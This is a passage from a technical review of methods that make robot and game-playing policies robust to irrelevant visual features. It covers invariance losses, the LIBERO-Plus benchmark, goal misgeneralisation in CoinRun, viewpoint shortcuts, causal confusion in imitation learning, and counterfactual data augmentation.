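Dupuis, Rabarisoa and colleagues (2023), in *VIBR*, argue for constraining only the value estimate. If two images give the same vector, they also give the same value, but the reverse does not hold. In the example with two units, (p, 0) and (0, p) have the same sum. Requiring equal values therefore leaves the network more freedom, which matters because control can depend on small visual details and any error in the representation limits the policy. Their loss compares the value estimate for one view with a target computed from another view of the same transition:

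[Q(o, a) − (r + γ·Q(o′_next, a_next))]².

Another term penalises variation in this error between pairs of views. The method outperformed earlier ones on a benchmark of simulated bodies with visual distractions. But the same freedom would allow the two-unit solution, which gives the same output for blue and white tables and may fail on a green one.

### IBIT

The method that Mozifian and colleagues built on their theorems about valid interventions, named IBIT, was an early attempt to test an invariance objective on a physical robot. It combines randomised table textures and background colours with random crops and shifts, and trains the encoder with a loss derived from the bisimulation metric. For two stored frames with vectors z_i and z_j, the loss is

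(‖z_i − z_j‖₁ − |R̂(z_i) − R̂(z_j)| − γ·W(P̂_i, P̂_j))².

R̂ is a learned model of the reward, P̂_i and P̂_j are predicted distributions of the next vector, and W is the distance between those distributions. The loss trains the distance between two vectors to match the difference in their predicted rewards plus W discounted by γ. If the predicted rewards differ by 0.3 and W is 0.5, then with γ = 0.99 the vectors should be 0.795 apart. Two frames that show the same arm pose and target on different tables should have a distance of zero.

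This loss works on any two frames, whereas feature matching requires two pictures of the same state. But it depends on the learned models, and an encoder that gave every frame the same vector would make all predictions equal and the loss zero. Training the encoder to predict rewards as well prevents this if rewards differ between states.

A second version, IBIT-REx, adds a penalty on unequal errors across training environments:

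β·Var(R_1, …, R_m) + R_1 + … + R_m,

where R_e is the error of the reward and transition models in environment e. Errors of 0.1 and 0.5 have the same sum as errors of 0.3 and 0.3, but their variance is 0.04 instead of zero, so the penalty favours the equal pair. This version needs to know which environment each frame came from. It also compares only average errors, so it can be satisfied by a network that represents matching states differently.

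Mozifian and colleagues compared both versions with DrQ, which trains on randomly shifted images, and with a standard agent that used neither shifts nor an invariance objective. All the agents trained with randomised textures and colours, with ten training runs per method. The tasks were reaching, pressing a button, and opening and closing a window with a simulated Sawyer arm, plus reaching with a simulated Jaco arm. The versions with an invariance objective generally did better in scenes with new colours and textures, though the better of the two depended on the task. Every method struggled to open the window.

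t-SNE arranges high-dimensional vectors as points on a plane. In t-SNE plots of the vectors learned for the Sawyer reaching task, IBIT placed matching states with different tables close together. DrQ arranged states by estimated value but did not bring matching states together. t-SNE can distort distances, so these plots are weaker evidence than a direct measurement.

The physical test used a Jaco arm with seven joints. The best policy from each method, trained entirely in simulation, made ten attempts to touch a target. IBIT succeeded in eight, IBIT-REx in seven and DrQ in five. With only ten attempts each, these differences are too small to show which method is better. If IBIT and DrQ were equally good and had 13 successes between them in 20 attempts, IBIT would get eight or more of them about 17% of the time. The test also doesn't measure how much the results would vary if training were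 repeated, because it used only one policy per method.

Even a clear difference would be hard to attribute to invariance alone, because IBIT, unlike DrQ, also learned to predict rewards and next states. Mozifian and colleagues also found the objectives difficult to use. The best settings differed between tasks, and the variance penalty made training unstable, probably because it was large early on.

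### LIBERO-Plus

More recent comparisons use larger models and many more trials, often on LIBERO-Plus. The original LIBERO benchmark has four sets of simulated tabletop tasks, and most current models solve nearly all of them. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) expands these into 10,030 tasks by changing one of seven factors: camera viewpoint, lighting, background texture, sensor noise, object layout, the robot's starting pose or the wording of the instruction. These factors are divided into 21 kinds of change.

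Each task also has a difficulty level from 1 to 5. According to *See What Matters* (2026), the level depends on how many of four representative models completed the task. A level 5 task was therefore hard for models available in 2025 but may be easy for later ones.

The gap in success rates between the two benchmarks has narrowed since the early results but has not closed. *RoboSeed* (2026) evaluated a version of the model ABot-M0 that succeeded in 96.75% of LIBERO episodes and, without further training, in 80.03% of LIBERO-Plus tasks. The LIBERO-Plus figure comes from one attempt at each of the 10,030 tasks.

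### Measuring sensitivity inside a network

In *PICA-WAM*, Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026) used LIBERO-Plus to measure what augmentation changes inside a network. They studied world action models, robot policies that also predict future video. These models learn from demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, so the results apply only indirectly to agents trained by reward.

In such a model, one set of layers, the video stream, predicts the next camera frames. It has to retain the lighting and table colour because these will appear in those frames too. A second set, the action stream, reads the video stream at every layer. Training on altered clips penalises information about appearance only when it changes the predicted action. This does not remove the information from the layers in between, and the video loss favours keeping it there.

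The group's remedy is to compare an altered clip with its original. A student network, the one in training, receives the altered clip. A teacher network, whose weights are a slow moving average of the student's, receives the original. The loss is

L_video + L_action − λ·cos(g(h_student), h_teacher),

where the first two terms are the usual prediction errors on the altered clip. The vectors h_student and h_teacher come from layers 8 and 20 of the action streams, g is a small network that maps one to the other, and λ = 0.05. Only the student receives gradients, so the representation of the altered clip moves towards that of the original. The teacher also works from a less noisy version of the future video, which makes it a better target. After training, only the student is needed.

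Zou and colleagues trained three versions of a model named Fast-WAM with the same data and schedule: one on original clips, one on altered clips, and one on altered clips with the alignment term. They then put the simulator in a given state and rendered it twice, once normally and once with a visual change. The random noise used to generate the action was the same both times, so any difference in the network came from the image. They define sensitivity as

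(distance between the vectors for the two renderings) / (distance between the vectors for two different moments).

The denominator uses normal renderings from the same episode, at least eight control steps apart. A sensitivity of 1 therefore means the visual change affects the vector as much as real movement in the scene does. The division allows comparisons between networks whose vectors differ in scale.

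| Training | Video stream, familiar changes | Video stream, new changes | Action stream, familiar changes | Action stream, new changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original clips | 0.610 | 0.755 | 0.407 | 0.486 |
| Altered clips | 0.530 | 0.655 | 0.146 | 0.189 |
| Altered clips and alignment | 0.369 | 0.455 | 0.057 | 0.075 |

The measurements come from layer 8 of each stream. Familiar changes were types of blur and fog that occurred in training, while new changes included a different background or camera position. On new changes, augmentation alone reduced the action stream's sensitivity by 61%, and alignment reduced it by 85%. Augmentation reduced the video stream's sensitivity by only 13%, as expected if video prediction preserves appearance.

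Alignment also reduced the video stream's sensitivity, although the added term applied only to the action stream. The predicted video was no worse than with augmentation alone. Compared with the baseline, both models predicted future frames less accurately for original images and more accurately for altered ones.

A network can contain information about the table without using it to choose an action, so sensitivity alone does not show that appearance affects behaviour. Zou and colleagues tested whether it does by taking the video features in a band of layers from the altered rendering and inserting them into the computation for the normal one. They kept everything else the same, so any change in the action had to come from those features.

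The two methods differed most clearly in layers 21–25 of the 30 video layers. With augmentation alone, sensitivity in these layers rose above that of the baseline, though it fell in the middle of the network. Inserting these layers' features from the altered rendering changed the action 84% as much as in the baseline with augmentation alone, and 35% as much with alignment. A measurement at layer 8 alone would have missed most of the effect that remained after augmentation.

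### From lower sensitivity to higher success

The table gives the same models' success rates, in per cent, on the LIBERO-Plus tasks for the five visual factors. The third row is a control in which the student and teacher received the same altered clip, so the alignment term never compared two appearances.

| Training | Lighting | Background | Sensor noise | Object layout | Camera | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
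| Original clips | 93.2 | 60.6 | 67.2 | 81.4 | 45.7 | 69.6 |
| Altered clips | 93.3 | 74.2 | 87.1 | 78.3 | 62.1 | 79.0 |
| Altered clips, alignment within a clip | 92.7 | 80.0 | 92.1 | 79.0 | 62.7 | 81.3 |
| Altered clips, alignment with the original | 94.1 | 79.3 | 94.6 | 82.6 | 64.7 | 83.1 |

Augmentation accounts for 9.4 of the 13.5 points of improvement. The alignment term added the other 4.1, but the control gained 2.3 of these without comparing appearances, because using a deeper layer of a steadier network as a target helped by itself. The invariance objective accounts for the remaining 1.8 points, a difference so small that repeating the training might change it.

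Compared with augmentation, alignment also reduced the action stream's sensitivity to new changes by more than half, a much larger effect than the gain in success. A gripper that ends up a few millimetres off can still grasp most objects, so some of the remaining sensitivity was probably harmless.

The full method brought large gains to some other models. LingBot-VA's success rate on randomised scenes in the RoboTwin 2.0 benchmark rose from 29.8% to 57.0%. InternW0-Δ was already robust, and its LIBERO-Plus average rose only from 92.8% to 93.3%, while its success rate with new camera positions fell from 90.6% to 86.7%. The baselines are the published models, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of alignment from that of the altered clips.

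The test on a physical two-armed robot has the same limitation. No version was trained on altered clips alone, so the results support the combination of altered clips and the alignment term, but not the alignment term in particular. The robot had to pick up one of eight objects, with 25 demonstrations for each, and the test used a new tabletop, three new objects and coloured lamps. The model OpenWAM-α succeeded in 33.1% of 160 trials after ordinary training and in 67.5% with the new method. Successes rose from 0 to 15 in 20 trials with an orange, but fell from 13 to 8 with a tissue.

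A comparison by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, points to a much larger benefit. They first trained an encoder to give similar vectors to altered versions of the same clip. They then trained a VLA to predict the encoder's vector for the next part of the clip and use that prediction to choose actions. A control model with the same policy architecture and altered data learned only to imitate actions. The two models scored about the same on the original LIBERO tasks, at 81.6% and 82.0%. Under four kinds of visual change from LIBERO-Plus, the model with the invariance objective averaged 69.1% and the control 38.2%.

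Half of this gap comes from sensor noise, where the model with the invariance terms succeeded 68.7% of the time and the control 6.3%. The difference was smallest under new lighting, at 69.4% against 56.8%. Both models were pretrained on altered data and then trained on the original LIBERO recordings. The invariance terms stayed active during this second stage, but the control had no such constraint against relying again on cues that worked in LIBERO. This may explain why augmentation alone did so much worse here than in the experiment by Zou and colleagues, who altered clips of the LIBERO tasks.

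Kim and colleagues also compared the vectors that their policy uses to choose actions. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, was 0.94 for the same movement under different appearances and 0.55 for different movements under the same appearance. Appearance still affected the vectors, but movement affected them much more.

### Why invariance alone can ignore too much

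A model can trivially satisfy an invariance objective alone by responding to every image in the same way. The reward or the expert's actions have to prevent this, but they do so only for distinctions that matter often enough in training, and a strong invariance penalty can outweigh them. Kim and colleagues warn that overly strong invariance may reduce performance under normal conditions.

Policies trained without an invariance objective can also fail to react to relevant changes. In *Beyond Appearance Shifts*, Liu, You and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, on LIBERO tasks. Its success rate fell from 98% to 89% under different lighting, but from 98.5% to 34% when the task called for a different object. The policy often kept making the movement for the original object, an error that more invariance to lighting would not have corrected.

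Their solution adds a small correction to the actions of a frozen policy. It trains on three instructions for the same scene: the original, a paraphrase and one that changes the task. One part of the loss is

max(0, m − ‖a_changed − a_original‖ + ‖a_paraphrase − a_original‖).

This term is zero once the changed instruction moves the action at least a margin m further from the original action than the paraphrase does. Across four tasks with a new target object, the success rate rose from 2.3% to 68.5%.

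### One term for stability and another for sensitivity

In *What to Ignore, What to React*, Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026) brought both requirements into reinforcement learning. Their method, PAIR-VLA, fine-tunes a VLA with PPO and compares each training image o with two variants. The first, o_same, changes the background and removes distracting objects, so the right action stays the same. The second, o_moved, shows the target in another position or orientation, so the right action will usually differ.

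The two added losses use the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they separate:

L_inv = E[D(π(· | o) ‖ π(· | o_same))]

L_sens = −E[min(c, D(π(· | o) ‖ π(· | o_moved)))].

The total loss is L_PPO + α·L_inv + β·L_sens. Gradients flow only through the policy's response to the original image, so the response to each variant serves as a fixed reference. Because of the limit c, separating the distributions further does not reduce the loss once they are different enough.

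Suppose a policy moves an arm left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. If a new background changes these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.23, which L_inv penalises. If the target moves to the right and the probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is zero and L_sens gives no reward. If they change to 0.2 and 0.8 instead, the divergence is 1.15, and with c = 0.8 the loss includes only 0.8 of that 1.15.

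The program builds the first variant by cutting out the robot, the target and the plate where the target belongs, and pasting them onto a picture of an empty scene with a different table. The result is m·o + (1 − m)·o_background, where the mask m is 1 on the cut-out parts and 0 elsewhere. For the second variant, the simulator moves or rotates the target and renders the scene again.

The experiments used a pick-and-place task in the simulator ManiSkill3 and two VLAs, OpenVLA and π0.5. The baseline, ordinary PPO, was trained with 16 table textures and varying objects, so it had domain randomisation but no invariance objective. The tests used new textures, new lighting, new target poses or more distracting objects. Success rates are percentages averaged over three evaluation runs of 128 episodes each.

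| Model and training | Table texture | Lighting | Target pose | Clutter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, PPO | 87.0 | 72.1 | 83.6 | 68.9 | 77.9 |
| OpenVLA, both terms | 94.5 | 80.5 | 90.6 | 82.4 | 87.0 |
| π0.5, PPO | 63.5 | 28.5 | 56.5 | 36.5 | 46.3 |
| π0.5, L_inv only | 72.9 | 44.6 | 67.9 | 50.0 | 58.9 |
| π0.5, L_sens only | 64.0 | 33.5 | 53.3 | 41.1 | 48.0 |
| π0.5, both terms | 80.2 | 51.7 | 69.4 | 50.2 | 62.9 |

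The average gain over PPO was 9.10 points for OpenVLA and 16.62 for π0.5. Success under new lighting improved even though the lighting never changed in training or in either variant. OpenVLA also learned faster, reaching 90% success under familiar conditions in about 80 training steps instead of 240.

Most of the gain for π0.5 came from L_inv, which added 12.61 points on its own. L_sens added only 1.73 points alone and about 4 when combined with L_inv. Although L_sens trains on changes in target pose, using it alone lowered success with new target poses, and adding it to L_inv raised that success by only 1.5 points. The addition helped more with new textures and lighting, by about 7 points each. One possible reason is that a policy trained to react to the target reacts less to other things, but the experiment doesn't test this.

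Training with L_inv alone did not make the policy lose track of the target, since success with new poses rose from 56.5% to 67.9%. Even with α = 4, four times the best weight in a separate comparison, the policy did better than ordinary PPO. There was therefore little danger of the policy ignoring too much in this task, where the reward depended on finding the target and the altered background never covered it. A task with a less frequent reward or a less careful mask would be a harder test.

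L_sens also requires more knowledge than L_inv, because the designer has to name a causal feature and intervene on it. Such an intervention usually changes the correct action. Peng and colleagues avoid having to supply the new action by requiring only that it differ from the old one, so the policy still has to learn the correct action from the reward.

The requirement can be wrong for particular frames. If the target moves a little while the gripper is far away, nearly the same action may be right. Turning a round object may require no change in the action. The limit c reduces the harm but doesn't identify these cases.

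The simulator made both variants easy to produce because it supplied exact masks and could move the target. Peng and colleagues suggest that a segmentation model could supply masks for camera images, but they tested the method only in simulation. Moving an object in a stored photograph is harder than replacing the background, because the program also has to fill in what was behind the object and adjust shadows.

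### Changes beyond those used in training

Augmentation or domain randomisation alone left the network responding to appearance in every experiment that measured this response. It often reduced the response substantially, but the reduction depended on how closely the test resembled the training alterations. In the CartPole experiment by Slaoui and colleagues, the broader training range covered half of all colours but no dark greys or black. Agents trained with random colours and agents trained with the invariance penalty both did poorly on dark grey and black backgrounds.

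Zou and colleagues measured the effect on a robot's movements by carrying out the next 32 predicted steps from each of two renderings and comparing where the gripper ended up. Without augmentation, the average distance between the two end positions was about 16 millimetres for both familiar and new visual changes. Augmentation reduced it by 42% for familiar changes, to 9.4 millimetres, but only by 32% for new ones, to 11.2 millimetres. Alignment reduced it by 66% for familiar changes and 62% for new ones. The loss of benefit would probably be larger for wholly unfamiliar changes, because training had already included small rotations, crops and changes of brightness, which partly resemble the new camera positions and lighting.

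Peng and colleagues could measure the effect of camera angle more precisely because they could vary it in steps. They trained π0.5 with the camera rotated by up to 20 degrees, this time using pairs of viewpoints in L_inv. Within that range, ordinary PPO and the new method both succeeded about 70% of the time. At 24 degrees, success fell to 27.9% for PPO and 38.3% for the new method, and at 28 degrees to 20.6% and 32.9%. The added terms clearly helped outside the training range, but the better policy's success rate still fell by nearly half just four degrees beyond it.

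## Experiments with planted correlations: what augmentation breaks and what it leaves

A policy with a low success rate under a new camera angle may have relied on the old angle, or it may be unable to recognise objects from the new one. An experimenter can tell these apart by planting a correlation between a spurious feature and the correct action in the training data, then breaking it in the test without showing the policy anything unfamiliar. In the example of the two benches, this would mean putting the target on the right of the blue table. If the arm reaches left, where targets on that table usually lay in training, it has used the colour, whereas stopping halfway points to some other problem.

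Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) name this difference in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something other than the reward, whereas in a capability failure the skills break down. The formal definition compares p_agt(τ), the average probability of the agent's path τ for agents that each pursue some reward function, with p_dev(τ), the path's average probability under simple reflex rules. Behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation if the reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

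In a small grid world, this calculation put the probability that an agent was pursuing a goal at 99.99% for one that walked straight to the goal's old location and 7% for one that mostly wandered at random. The calculation needs a list of all possible goals. In larger environments this is impractical, so researchers watch where the agent goes instead.

### A coin that is always at the right-hand end

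Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun with PPO, placing the coin next to the wall at the right end of every level. During testing, they put the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

An agent that runs right sometimes hits the coin by accident, so the group calculated how often this would happen if the coin were invisible. The agents hit the visible coin more often than that, so it had some influence on them. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with another learning algorithm and ten training runs. Their agents earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not.

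Agents trained by Langosco's group went for the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. That would be 2,000 of the group's usual 100,000 levels. A larger share of these counterexamples helped further. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each training level, and their agents then coped with coins anywhere in the level.

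Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, a mouse in a maze game, to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position during training within a region around the corner. Results improved as the region grew, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, possibly because heading for the corner still brings the mouse close to the cheese when the region is small.

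Moving the coin changes the state, whereas recolouring leaves the coin at the right-hand end. With texture randomisation, the reward therefore still doesn't favour seeking the coin over running to the end. Randomisation could only change which behaviour is easier to learn, and it could favour either one, because random colours could make the coin or the end wall harder to recognise. This is an inference from the structure of the task, since Langosco and colleagues did not test augmentation. The gains that Lee and colleagues reported on unseen CoinRun themes do not settle which behaviour becomes easier to learn.

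The actor and the critic had learned different shortcuts. Over 950 images, the critic's value estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. Langosco's group then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent touched the wall, but the actor kept moving through it in all 114 cases. So the critic depended on the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. An objective like VIBR's, which constrains only the value estimate, could therefore leave the actor's shortcut in place.

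Recolouring should have a more direct effect in another of the group's mazes. The target during training was a yellow diagonal line, and the test offered a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem, the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. If random convolution had changed the line's colour throughout training, only its shape would have identified it. But the training rewards fit "find the line" and "find the yellow object" equally well, so recolouring would help only if the designer wanted the agent to find the line.

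### Camera viewpoint paired with the task

Large robot datasets can contain spurious correlations that nobody planted. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded episodes, combines datasets from many laboratories, each with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. Xing and colleagues counted 182,158 task instructions in 27 of these datasets, and only 165 occurred in more than one. In simulation, they told three policies trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three tried to pick up a can of cola, a task from a different dataset.

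Their theory explains how such correlations arise. Let u be a relevant feature, such as the object's position, and v an irrelevant one, such as the viewpoint. The data consist of two equal halves, and u and v are independent within each half. They can still be correlated in the combined data, because the half is a common cause of both, like the bench in the laboratory example. The measure of correlation is normalised mutual information:

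Ī(u, v) = 2·I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)).

I is the number of bits that one feature reveals about the other, and H is a feature's entropy in bits. Ī is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

The first proposition covers halves that share no positions and no viewpoints. In that case,

Ī = 4 / (C + 4),

where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within each half. The viewpoint reveals which half an episode comes from, which is one bit, and nothing more about the position. So I = 1. Each feature's total entropy is its average entropy within the halves plus one bit for the half, so H(u) + H(v) = C/2 + 2, which gives the formula.

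With one position and one viewpoint per half, C = 0 and Ī = 1. With four equally likely positions and four equally likely viewpoints per half, C = 8 and Ī = 1/3. Xing's group conclude that variety within each half weakens the spurious correlation. However, the viewpoint still gives one bit of information about the position. In the first case it narrows two possible positions to one, and in the second it narrows eight to four, so it becomes a poorer substitute for looking at the object.

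The second proposition allows the halves to overlap:

Ī ≤ 1 − C / (C + 4 − O).

O measures the overlap. For each feature in each half, it adds the share of episodes whose value of that feature also occurs in the other half, so it ranges from 0 to 4. The bound is zero when the overlap is complete.

This bound does not hold in general. Suppose the table is blue in 90% of the episodes at bench 1 and 10% at bench 2, and the target lies on the left in 90% and 10% as before. Both colours and both positions occur at both benches, so O = 4 and the bound says there is no correlation. Yet the target lies on the left in 82% of the episodes with a blue table, and Ī is 0.32. The proof treats u and v as independent wherever the halves overlap, but they are independent only within each half. The exact relation for two equal halves is

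p(u, v) − p(u)·p(v) = ¼ · [p₁(u) − p₂(u)] · [p₁(v) − p₂(v)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the distributions in the two halves. The correlation vanishes if either feature has the same distribution in both. An augmentation can therefore remove it by equalising the viewpoints alone, without changing where the objects are.

Xing and colleagues also calculated which feature a model learns first. In a linear model that starts with all weights at zero, the first training step changes each weight in proportion to its feature's covariance with the correct output. Moving the two halves further apart in one feature increases that covariance. In Open X-Embodiment, the images differ more between datasets than the instructions do, which may explain why the policies followed the scene and ignored the instruction.

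### Breaking the pairing in simulation and on a robot

The simulated experiments used ten LIBERO tasks, in which an arm moves a bowl from one of ten starting positions to a red plate. Xing's group measured success rates and also measured reliance on the viewpoint directly. Reviewers watched each test video and scored it 1 if the arm clearly did the task associated with the viewpoint, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it attempted the right task, even if it failed.

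Widening the range of viewpoints within each half, or bringing the two ranges closer together, lowered this shortcut score for all three policies and eventually raised success above zero. The score fell before the success rate began to rise, so a researcher who looked only at success rates would have missed the first improvement. More object positions helped the two policies that received instructions but not Diffusion Policy, which works from images alone.

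For the physical test, the group fine-tuned π0, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence, on two tasks. They recorded one task only from the left camera and the other only from the right, then tested each task from the other camera. One attempted remedy added real demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both cameras. The other used the image generator ZeroNVS to redraw every recorded frame from the other camera's viewpoint.

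| Training data | Shortcut score | Success with swapped pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 0.6 | 20% |
| Third object added, both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Redrawn viewpoints added | 0.15 | 55% |

With about ten trials per condition, the difference between the two remedies could be chance. Both did much better than the original recordings.

The third object reduced the correlation without removing it. If the object appears in half of each camera's episodes, Ī falls from 1 to 0.4, because the camera still identifies the task in the other half. Yet the shortcut score fell to zero. As with the 2% of CoinRun levels, counterexamples can be enough to prevent the shortcut even when much of the correlation remains.

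Redrawing the viewpoints is data augmentation, unlike adding the third object. If the redrawn frames were perfect, both tasks would appear equally often from both viewpoints, and the correlation would vanish. Visible flaws could preserve it, because real frames from the left would still always show the first task and flawed frames from the left would always show the second. A network that detected the flaws could then infer the task, which may account for some of the remaining failures. Colour jitter would not have removed the pairing, because it leaves each camera's viewpoint recognisable.

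Xing and colleagues also swapped objects between images. In the recordings, a banana always appeared on a yellow tablecloth in front of the left camera, and a watermelon on a bare table in front of the right one. The program cut out the fruit, filled in the background and pasted the other fruit in the same place. It then added the original fruit elsewhere in the picture as a distraction. The recorded movement still led to the right place, but it was now paired with a different object and instruction.

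The shortcut score on the physical arm fell from 0.8 to about 0.25. A similar swap in the SIMPLER simulator also lowered the score from a baseline of 1.0. The group did not report success rates for these swaps because it was too difficult to cut out objects and repair the background precisely. The results show that the policies relied less on the scene, but not that they completed more tasks.

### The previous action on the screen

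Spurious features can also come from the expert's own behaviour. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. In recordings, the light predicts braking. A policy that learns to brake when the light is on will not brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after braking has begun.

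De Haan and colleagues drew a small symbol showing the previous action on frames from three Atari games and trained policies to imitate recorded play. Policies trained with the symbol either needed many more demonstrations to match those trained without it or never caught up. In Pong, the policy trained with the symbol predicted the expert's actions better on recordings held back from training but scored lower when it played the game.

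In recorded play, the previous action predicts the current one well because experts often repeat an action for several frames. When the policy plays, the symbol shows the policy's own last action, so one mistake can lead to the next. Testing on held-back recordings cannot reveal the problem, since they contain the same correlation. The group reprinted a similar result from a driving simulator. A policy that saw the car's past positions predicted the expert better than one that did not, but it drove little more than half as far and had about twice as many collisions.

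Recolouring would leave the symbol legible, since a white 3 that turns green is still a 3. Shifting the image by a few pixels would only move the symbol. Replacing the symbol with a random one would break the correlation, but the designer would have to know the symbol was there.

De Haan and colleagues propose intervening on the policy's inputs. A separate network compresses each Pong frame into 30 numbers. The policy then trains with random subsets of these numbers hidden, in effect learning 2³⁰ policies at once, one for each subset. Finally, the program plays some episodes with different subsets and fits a linear model to find which numbers raise the score. In Pong and UpNDown, this raised the score to that of a policy given the same compressed input without the symbol.

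The method needs each input variable to represent either a cause of the expert's actions or a spurious feature, not a mixture. Deliberately mixing the variables in MountainCar, a simple control task, lowered the reward after 30 test episodes from −137 to −145, and from −140 to −165 for the version that asks the expert for the right action. The method also requires the policy to act in the environment or an expert to answer questions, so it does not replace a real intervention.

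Several consecutive frames can often reveal the previous action without a symbol. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. The designer can't simply remove these frames, because the agent needs them to judge speed. Applying the same augmentation to every frame in the stack preserves the motion between them.

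*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) groups the copycat problem with the viewpoint shortcut and several others, and notes that each has needed its own fix. None of these fixes has been shown to work on any of the other problems. Asking an expert for the right action while the policy runs is a more general remedy, but it takes a lot of resources.

### Masking objects and recording the expert's gaze

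*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) introduces OREO, a method that hides whole objects at random during training. A network first learns to describe each part of an image with one of 512 codes. Parts that look alike, such as the two paddles in Pong, tend to get the same or similar codes. While the policy trains, the program switches off each code with probability 0.5, which removes all the parts with that code from the encoder's output. Cutout, by contrast, may hide half a paddle or nothing important.

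The group compared OREO with two ordinary augmentations, cutout and random shift, and with DropBlock, which hides random blocks of the encoder's output. They used 27 Atari games, with and without the previous-action symbol. The scores are averages over the games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is human level.

| Training method | Without symbol | With symbol | Loss due to symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
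| Plain imitation | 82.0 | 73.2 | 8.8 |
| Cutout | 75.0 | 69.5 | 5.5 |
| Random shift | 91.7 | 88.1 | 3.6 |
| DropBlock | 99.0 | 91.7 | 7.3 |
| OREO | 114.9 | 105.6 | 9.3 |

OREO had the highest average in both versions, though much of its lead came from a few games. With the symbol, its median score was 51.2, compared with 44.1 for plain imitation and 47.6 for random shift. But adding the symbol lowered OREO's average score as much as it lowered plain imitation's. OREO improved the policies in general, but these averages provide no evidence that it made them less sensitive to the planted feature.

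Park and colleagues argue that the unaltered games contain spurious features of their own. In Pong, a policy trained on normal frames did poorly when they hid the score display, while a policy trained with the display hidden played well whether or not it was visible. OREO may have reduced reliance on such features, or it may have worked as a general regulariser. Its limited effect on the symbol is understandable, because the symbol is missing only about half the time in training. The policy must learn to manage without it but can still use it when it appears, and at test time it is always visible. All the frames were grey, so the comparison provides no evidence about colour augmentation.

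GABRIL, a later method, uses a recording of where the expert looked. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, tracked people's eyes during 1,160 minutes of play in 15 Atari games. For each frame, they made a mask g that is bright around the points where the player looked at that moment and shortly before and after. The training loss is

L = L_imitation + λ·‖A(o) − g‖²,

apart from a scaling constant. A(o) is a map of how strongly the encoder responds to each region of the image. The loss encourages a strong response where the expert looked and a weak one elsewhere. The finished policy does not need an eye tracker.

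The table shows the average improvement over plain imitation, in per cent.

| Training method | Without symbol | With symbol |
|---|---|---|
| OREO | 13.0 | 11.3 |
| GABRIL | 13.0 | 27.1 |
| OREO and GABRIL | 21.9 | 29.3 |

OREO and GABRIL performed equally well in the normal games. Adding the symbol doubled GABRIL's advantage over plain imitation but left OREO's about the same, which supports the view that OREO's benefit is mostly general. GABRIL did not remove the problem either. In Qbert, the symbol reduced GABRIL's score from 9,306 to 5,840 and plain imitation's from 8,646 to 3,597.

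The symbol is probably an easy case for this method. If the group added it to the frames after recording, as their description suggests, the players could not have looked at it. By contrast, a flashing light in a real laboratory might attract an expert's gaze without affecting the task. Gaze also shows where the relevant information is, but not which property matters. An expert who looks at a red target may be using its colour, its shape or only its position. Banayeeanzade and colleagues add that their method does not address the copycat problem.

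### Recombining recorded scenes

Unlike recolouring, object-level counterfactual augmentation can change positions and speeds. Pitis, Creager and Garg (2020) introduced one such method, CoDA, in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics*. It works on states made up of separate objects. Suppose two recordings each show an arm pushing a block while a ball rolls across the far side of the table. If the ball and the arm do not affect each other at that moment, a program can combine the arm and block from the first recording with the ball from the second. The result is a physically possible step that nobody recorded. With n suitable recordings, there are up to n² combinations.

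The independence is usually temporary. The ball and the block move separately until they collide, and a swap at the moment of collision would produce an impossible step. CoDA therefore needs a handwritten or learned test to determine which objects affect one another at each step.

Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024) use a narrower test in *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*. Their method, CAIAC, estimates how much the agent's action affects each object's next state. It then replaces only the objects that the action does not affect, using objects from other recordings.

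An object can determine what the arm should do even when the arm does not affect it. For example, moving a target that the arm has not yet reached changes the right action. If the program moves the target in a recorded step and recalculates the reward, a reinforcement learning method can still use that step, because it learns what an action leads to even when the action is a poor one. Plain imitation would copy the old action and learn to reach for where the target used to be.

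Recombination is also limited to the values in the recordings. At the two benches, the target appears on both sides, so a program could pair either position with either table. In the original CoinRun levels, every recorded coin is at the right-hand end, so swapping coins between levels leaves them all there.

Both methods assume the state is already a list of objects. With camera images, a program first has to find the objects, cut them out and repair the background, and Xing and colleagues had difficulty with these steps.

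### Learning from several real environments

Zhang and colleagues developed an invariant prediction method for block MDPs, which are tasks where every image determines the underlying state. The designer does not have to pick a transformation by hand, and only needs to supply data from several environments and record which environment each sample came from. The method keeps features whose predictions hold in every environment, so it can reject a spurious location or movement as readily as a spurious colour, provided the correlation differs between environments.

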